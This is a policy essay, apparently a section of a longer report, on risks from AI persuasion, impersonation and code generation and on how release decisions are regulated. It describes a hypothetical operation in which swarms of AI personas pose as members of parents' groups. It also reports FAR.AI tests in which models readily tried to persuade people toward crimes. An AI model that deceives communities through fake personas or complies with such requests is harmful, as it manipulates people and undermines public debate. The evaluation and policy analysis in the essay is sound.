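In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that coordinate among themselves, join online communities and make it look as though many people independently agree. Velez and colleagues point out, reassuringly, that a chatbot can't make people argue with it, but an invented person in a group they already belong to might not need an argument to influence them.

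Such a system would use all three capabilities. Impersonation provides the personas, each with a name, a history and a way of talking. Code generation provides the software that opens and runs the accounts and adapts when the platform changes its defences. Persuasion lets each persona answer critics and make friends, whereas an older botnet could only repeat slogans. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the argument to Africa, adds that operators could combine cultural and political cues to build personas that a community mistakes for its own members.

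These personas can influence people without winning an argument. Suppose a parents' group has 200 active members, of whom 40 distrust a vaccine, and an operator adds 60 personas who distrust it too. The doubters now appear to be 100 of 260 members, or 38% of the group instead of 20%, and a parent who was unsure may decide that the doubts are normal. To create the same impression in a national debate with 2 million participants, the operator would need 600,000 personas. Coordinated personas are therefore most plausible in small communities. The new danger is that one operator could enter thousands of these communities at once, which used to require thousands of paid staff.

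Many things have to go right for the operator's plan to work. The platform must fail to spot the accounts, even though they are run from the same place and promote the same view. Group administrators must let strangers in. The personas must keep up their stories for months, and the real members must care what newcomers think. Hackenburg and colleagues expect access to online platforms to become more secure as AI improves, which would make the first step of the plan harder.

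Schroeder and colleagues say that the eventual impact isn't predetermined, and the African study describes its case as a plausible scenario. That description seems right, because the parts all exist but nobody has yet documented an operation in which they worked together on a large scale. Single chatbots have had little effect, but a developer can't dismiss the threat for that reason, because the mechanism is different.

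### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the main dangers in its Preparedness Framework until April 2025, when it revised the framework and took persuasion out. The company now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. Tracking means testing for the capability before release and preparing safeguards.

| Criterion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm |
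| Measurable | Tests of the capability closely follow the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Net new | Nobody could cause it on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right |

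OpenAI wrote that the risks of persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", citing its definition of severe harm but not discussing the other four criteria. It argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and said it would deal with them elsewhere. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the alternatives: rules on how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. The company also supports technical standards and state laws on labelling AI-generated content.

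The severity criterion excludes most manipulation because it counts only deaths, injuries and financial losses. But many people would consider a stolen election worse than a large financial loss.

Some propaganda would meet that definition. Radio broadcasts helped to incite the Rwandan genocide in 1994, in which hundreds of thousands of people died. But because this was possible with radio, similar harm from AI propaganda would not clearly be "net new". To satisfy both criteria, someone would have to show that AI lets a much smaller or poorer group do what once needed a broadcaster. Schroeder and colleagues fear roughly this, and it isn't unreasonable to demand evidence for it.

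In 2026 OpenAI reintroduced harmful manipulation as a category in its separate governance framework, defining it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", which includes influence operations and election interference. The company estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for its other three categories, but not yet for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

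There is a good argument for that preference. A persuasive message about a vaccine looks the same whether a health service or a propagandist asked for it. Propagandists are recognizable by their pattern of requests, such as 500 accounts asking for the same message in different voices, and only someone monitoring the service can see that pattern. The argument doesn't extend beyond hosted models, because nobody can monitor the use of open weights, which OpenAI has also published.

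### Google's threshold and DeepSeek's levels

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its own. In the April 2026 version, Google describes the danger as people misusing models with "high manipulative capabilities" in ways that "could reasonably result in large scale harm". This description sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, so a corrupted election could count.

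Much depends on where the threshold for "high" is set. In April, Google also introduced lower warning levels, called tracked capability levels, for significant risks that fall short of severe. It set these for weapons and for risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not for manipulation. A model that is moderately good at manipulating people can therefore be released without special precautions, which is a weakness if the most likely harm comes from small effects on very many people.

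A threshold for what a model can do also doesn't determine what it will agree to do. The research organisation FAR.AI tests models' willingness to persuade, with requests that range from arguing that cake is better than pie to convincing someone to join a terrorist group. Leading models almost always refuse to help with a crime directly, but in August 2025 many readily tried to persuade other people to commit one. In a follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even without a trick to get round its safeguards.

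The company with a formal threshold for manipulation had the more compliant model, while the company that had dropped the subject from its main framework had made progress. The test covers only one Gemini model, which Google has since replaced, and a model that tries to persuade somebody may not succeed. Still, the result suggests that ordinary refusal training may currently matter more than whether a company's framework mentions persuasion.

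The Chinese company DeepSeek assesses four areas before publishing a model's weights, including harmful manipulation. Its red lines have no numbers attached, and a numerical limit on manipulation would be hard to define because manipulation, unlike deaths, has no obvious unit.

DeepSeek's comparison with other models is easier to apply, because researchers can rank models by persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) ranked seven models from four companies, using two survey experiments with a total of 19,145 responses or participants. Overall, the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Such a ranking can show that a new model is more persuasive than any that people can already download, but not whether the most persuasive model on the list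 is dangerous.

### Measuring the risk before release

Developers can measure some of the risk from persuasion before they release a model. They can test how much a conversation with the model changes people's opinions, whether it persuades better than human experts, how accurate its claims are and which requests it refuses. Researchers have now measured all of these. Developers can't find out in advance who will use the model for propaganda or how many people they will reach. The strongest argument for leaving persuasion out of pre-release testing, that nobody can measure the risk in advance, is therefore only partly true.

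But tests for hacking have the same limit. AISI's test on a simulated company network showed that a model could break in, but did not measure how many criminals would try. Developers test for hacking anyway and estimate the rest, so uncertainty about the attackers is not a good reason to skip testing for persuasion.

A better argument is that a high score means something different on a hacking test than on a persuasion test. Breaking into a well-defended network would be harmful without the owner's permission, but a model that moves opinion by 13 points may have explained the evidence well. Persuasiveness is as useful to a health service as to a propagandist, so a limit based on it alone would hold back good models along with dangerous ones. Developers could instead look at how a model persuades, for instance whether it invents facts when told to win by any means, or keeps up a false identity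 for weeks.

Small effects also take large samples to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in a yes-or-no opinion, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 1,600 people in each of two groups. For a 1-point change, it needs about 39,000 in each. Asking people's opinions beforehand would reduce both numbers. A company can easily afford to run the smaller test on every new model, but the larger one would be a serious undertaking. The larger test is the one needed for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because at that scale 1-point effects matter.

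Reach can also be partly measured. Vector Political's texts give a rate for people who reply to a campaign, and a developer could commission small trials of other methods with consenting participants. The results would be rough, but developers already use rough estimates of the number of attackers when they assess cyberattack risk. The claim that the risk from persuasion can't be measured before release is therefore too strong. Developers can measure persuasion well and reach poorly, but they can hardly measure the effect of a thousand coordinated personas.

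### Whether the harm wears off

A related argument for less precaution is that the effects of persuasion fade, and the experiments support this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 15% remained after a median of ten months. The extra generosity towards Save the Children had disappeared within five months.

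Decisions can outlast the opinions that led to them. A government elected on a false rumour stays in office for its full term, and a parent who refuses a vaccine during an outbreak can't go back and accept it. The effect of persuasion on a decision therefore depends on how soon the decision follows. An influence operation in the last week before a vote would keep most of its effect, while one that ended ten months earlier would have lost nearly all of it. A developer worried about elections could fairly easily avoid launching its most persuasive model, or loosening its rules on political content, in the final weeks of a campaign.

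Repetition might also make an effect last longer. Nobody has tested whether a persona that talks to the same person every week can prevent the effect from fading, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. There is also no comparable measurement of how long people take to recover trust in public debate once they suspect that many of the participants are fake. CNA's experts thought that deeper divisions and distrust could outlast an election even if the propaganda itself failed.

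OpenAI's fifth criterion also depends on whether anyone has a feasible remedy. Telling people that a message came from an AI doesn't seem to be one, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Warning people that the model is biased works better. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Those who first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party argued back more and changed their views 28% less than the others. Nearly three-quarters of the effect remained despite the warning. Because ChatGPT was correcting a misconception in this study, the result also suggests that a political party could use the same warning to make its supporters less likely to accept accurate information.

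## Who must prove what before release

A developer that tests a new model's persuasiveness usually also decides what the result means and whether to release the model. A law can change this by moving the burden of proof, which determines who must produce the evidence, or by raising or lowering the standard of proof, which determines how much evidence is enough.

### When the burden decides the outcome

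Suppose a developer and a government agree that a coding model is acceptable if the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack is below 1%. After studying the same tests, both think there is a 60% chance that the model meets this limit. If the standard of proof is "more likely than not", the usual standard in civil lawsuits, the developer can release the model whichever side has the burden of proof. If the standard is 95%, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

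| Chance that the model is within the limit | Balance of probabilities | 95% standard, burden on the developer | 95% standard, burden on the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Release | Release | Release |
| 60% | Release | Withhold | Release |
| 40% | Withhold | Withhold | Release |
| 3% | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

If the standard of proof is 95% confidence, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof whenever the probability that a model is safe to release is between 5% and 95%. Estimates of misuse are so rough that most disputed models would probably fall in that range.

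Politicians tend to say who should bear the burden of proof but not what standard the proof must meet. Celeste Maloy, a Republican member of Congress, said that AI companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That puts the burden on the companies, but they would still need to know what evidence is sufficient.

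### Four arrangements

The loosest arrangement lets developers judge themselves. President Trump has encouraged this "self-policing". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026 that relies largely on internal and external auditors. Developers know their models best and can act quickly. But Senator Adam Schiff, quoted in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, thinks voluntary promises won't last because there is "too much profit motive" and too much pressure from competitors.

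A developer can also publish its reasoning. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, whereas in 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models. Publication lets outsiders criticise a developer's thresholds, but they still have to trust its account of the tests.

Outside testers check the developer's own account of its model. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that food and drug companies aren't the sole judges of their own products. They object that Google alone decided where one of its thresholds lay, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. They also want outsiders to help set the thresholds, including one for persuasion and manipulation. ARI (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory independent audits and government-set standards.

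Under the strictest arrangement, a developer needs a regulator's approval before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) warns that the strength of an approval rule would depend on the capacity of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release. The paper suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

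A regulator also has to choose between a vague standard and one that may soon be out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe, and closely supervising how developers apply them. The paper assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. More precise rules would follow as knowledge improves. Until then, a developer would have the burden of proof without knowing exactly how high the standard was.

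### The rules in force

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to justify releasing them. Most of them can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, under which they send the Commission's AI Office a report justifying a model's risks by the time it goes on the market. They don't have to wait for permission, so the Commission has to act if it wants to stop a release. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

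The Code lists cyberattack and harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, so it covers writing code and persuasion. It does not list impersonation, though the Act's rules on labelling and nudification cover parts of that risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, but it gives the state no power to approve or block a model. The Act defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack or theft counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so one that a criminal directs at each step may fall outside the definition. Ordinary voice-cloning fraud and political persuasion also fall outside it. *United States*, by Tam, describes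 two more state laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and an Illinois law requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

A federal executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Five Democratic senators complained of an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" that could push customers towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Their complaint is reasonable, because developers can't prepare evidence for a test with unpublished terms.

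### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations to check models but would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Maloy supports, would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards even before internal use.

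| Law or proposal | Who checks the model | Can the government stop a release? | Fit with the three capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer, which reports to the AI Office | Yes, if it intervenes | Code and persuasion; impersonation mainly through other rules |
| California's act | Developer, which publishes its framework | No | Very large attacks or thefts by a model acting alone |
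| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Yes | Clearest for code |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Yes, release needs approval | Clearest for code |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Yes | Clearest for code |

Of the three capabilities, writing code fits the sponsors' stated aims best. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes FRONTIER as aimed at catastrophic risk. Schiff has spoken of catastrophic misuse and attacks on the financial system, and Jacobs of critical infrastructure and national security. A large cyberattack fits any of these concerns, but thousands of small frauds or a slow campaign of persuasion would be much harder to include.

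Congress has mostly treated impersonation as an offence by the user. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists one bill that would ban digital impersonation with intent to defraud and another that would require people who use AI to emulate a human in calls or texts to disclose it. Neither bill would require a developer to prove anything before releasing a voice model.

Time limits can also shift the burden of proof. The American AI Security Act, a separate bill, would have the National Security Agency review models for cyber threats and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An understaffed agency would let dangerous models through under this bill, rather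 than delaying good ones as it would under a strict approval rule.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months.

### Testing, approval and liability

Economists have studied which arrangement would serve society best. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that chooses how novel to make its system. More novel systems are more useful, but their harm is harder to predict. The developer can test its system on a few users before deciding whether to release it to everyone.

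Suppose a system is worth 100 units to its users, who pay the developer all 100. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning follows the model.) Any harm falls equally on ten people, one of whom is the developer. If *u* is the benefit, *h* the harm to each person and *N* the number of people other than the developer, release is good for society only if

*h* ≤ *u* / (*N* + 1)

which here means no more than 10 units of harm each. A developer that cares only about its own share will release the system as long as *h* is no more than *u*, or 100.

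Before any test, there is a 10% chance that the system does 200 units of harm to each of 10 people and a 90% chance that it does none. The expected total harm is 0.1 × 200 × 10 = 200 units, twice the benefit, so society would want a test first. The developer compares its own expected loss with the 100 units it would earn.

| Rule | Developer's expected loss from an untested release | Developer's choice |
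|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0.1 × 200 = 20 | Release untested |
| Full liability for harm to the other nine | 20 + 0.1 × 1,800 = 200 | Test first |
| Liability capped at revenue | 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 30 | Release untested |

Full liability works, but few companies could pay for a disaster. If liability is capped, the developer gambles, because other people bear most of the harm in the worst outcome. But capped liability is enough if the law makes the developer test the system before release. A developer whose test reveals 200 units of harm per person knows that claims would take all its revenue, so it withdraws the system without a regulator's order.

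Mandatory testing alone is not enough because, without liability, the developer would still release a system that did 40 units of harm to each person. Approval is not enough either. A regulator could refuse every system that did more than 10 units of harm to each person, but the developer would still ignore nine-tenths of the harm from the systems that passed, and so would build riskier systems than society wants. Testing combined with capped liability avoids both problems, but it delays some systems that were safe enough to release at once. Guerreiro and colleagues think this drawback is small if the trial is short compared with the system's useful life.

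The result depends on several assumptions:

- A trial with very few users reveals the harm perfectly.
- The developer can withdraw the system afterwards.
- A court can measure the harm and trace it to the developer.
- The developer and society agree on the odds before the test.

Misuse causes problems for all four. A trial with vetted users may include no criminals, and the victim of a cloned voice can seldom tell which company's model produced it. Nobody can withdraw open weights once they are released. When release is irreversible and testing is impossible, the policy recommended under the same model is to limit how novel a system may be.

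A revised version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) drops the last assumption and allows the developer to be more optimistic than society. If the developer in the example thinks the chance of harm is 2%, it expects to lose only 0.02 × 200 × 10 = 40 under full liability, and it releases the system untested. A tax could correct for this only if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, but developers would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less. In this case, the best policy is for the regulator to limit the size of the trial and then approve or refuse wider release.

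The apparent reversal arises because the 2026 model begins with a finished system, so the developer no longer chooses how risky a system to build. That choice was why approval alone fell short before. A government worried about both reckless design and developers' optimism would have grounds for combining testing, approval and liability. Guerreiro and colleagues also measure success by society's estimate of the risk. If the developer's estimate were more accurate, approval would block good systems.

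The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the full combination, but it would make developers liable for *unintended* actions by their models against third parties. A voice model that does what a fraudster asks has done nothing unintended, so this liability probably wouldn't cover most misuse.

### Whether to wait for proof of harm

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects to making regulators prove harm to a high standard before they act. Such a standard leads governments to neglect dangers that nobody has studied yet. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and AI companies control much of the evidence about their own models. The paper therefore recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to document their models, let outsiders study them and report incidents.

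AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, just as they don't restrict groceries, electricity or the web without specific evidence of harm. It says restrictions should be a last resort, for risks that are unacceptable and that cheaper measures can't reduce. It also treats confidence in an estimate as part of the size of a risk, so a poorly supported danger counts for less.

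This is reasonable for dangers that rest on speculation alone, but an uncertain estimate may be too low as well as too high. The evidence has also changed since August 2025, when the article stated that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". AISI's tests on simulated company networks make that claim hard to maintain for hacking, though it still fairly describes what has been documented about AI persuasion in elections.

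The two sides disagree less than it seems. AI Frontiers would accept mandatory outside evaluation before release and a written justification of the decision, which would produce much of the evidence that Casper and colleagues want. They still disagree about what should happen to the model while that evidence is being gathered. This matters most for open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published. Supporters of publishing them can fairly object that a developer could keep asking for one more study indefinitely, so any delay should come with a date and a result that would end it.

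### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, would put less effort into controlling who has a model and more into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief. A spam filter, a browser or a bank has more context, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse there. They also argue that limits on access are hard to enforce and leave everyone relying on a few companies, whose failure would then affect everybody.

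Resilience has a large practical advantage because it works against every model, including stolen and downloaded ones. The government also doesn't have to predict which model will be dangerous.

Supporters of restriction can answer that defences take time and money, and that the people who need them most have the least of both. A small clinic can't install every patch within hours, and no spam filter removes fake members from a parents' group. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that restrictions only postpone the problem, because downloadable models catch up within months. Both answers are sound for code, where a delay helps most if people use it to fix flaws. For voice cloning, the case for resilience is stronger, now that free tools are widely available.

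### Who chooses the users

Restricted release also gives a private company the power to decide who gets a valuable tool. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies automate their work with models they can only rent from a few firms. The worry applies to trusted access even when the company chooses carefully. A competitor or critic of Anthropic, for instance, had no right to join Project Glasswing.

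Open weights don't fully solve this problem. As AI Frontiers concedes, the most capable models may cost so much that only a few rich firms can build them, and those firms may stop publishing weights whenever it suits them. A narrower remedy would require companies to publish their criteria for access, give reasons when they refuse someone and allow appeals to an outsider. That would leave the restriction in place but make it harder to abuse.

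Critics also charge that approval rules protect established companies from competition. If approval cost $5 million per model, it would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $50 million. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that its duties apply only to developers with substantial research spending, which exempts smaller firms (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). This largely answers the worry about start-ups, but a well-funded developer of open models would still cross the spending threshold and face rules that are easier to meet for companies that keep control of their weights.

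But large companies don't always lobby for strict rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than FRONTIER and would arguably make it harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release. Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. An established company can gain from a rule that keeps rivals out or from one that requires little of anyone, so its support for a bill is weak evidence of the bill's quality.

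Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed addressing safety and concentration together. Her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require AI companies to have a public charter and to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in government facilities before release. Companies could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both. Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, which would replace the companies' power to choose with considerable political power over them.

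### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began embedding outside assessors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei offered them desks, access badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six METR staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

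People with this kind of access can find out things that a published report doesn't show, such as whether the company ran the tests it describes, whether it left out an awkward result, and whether staff disagreed about the decision. They may also be able to test the final safeguards before a launch, which AISI could not properly do with GPT-5.5. Such access makes it harder for a company to mislead the public about what it knew.

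Assessors can't discover what the company doesn't know, such as how many criminals will want the model or what people will do with downloaded weights. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored the bill for National Security Agency reviews, points out that outside testing organisations also lack the security clearances to replace the government. So they may never see the intelligence on foreign attackers that would show how dangerous a coding model is. The four organisations are known mainly for studying how models behave and how they work internally, so they may focus less on fraud and election campaigns.

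Anthropic compares its assessors from METR to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal powers, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and can't stop a release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) calls for a law requiring every company to admit independent monitors, since the companies with most to hide are the least likely to invite them in.
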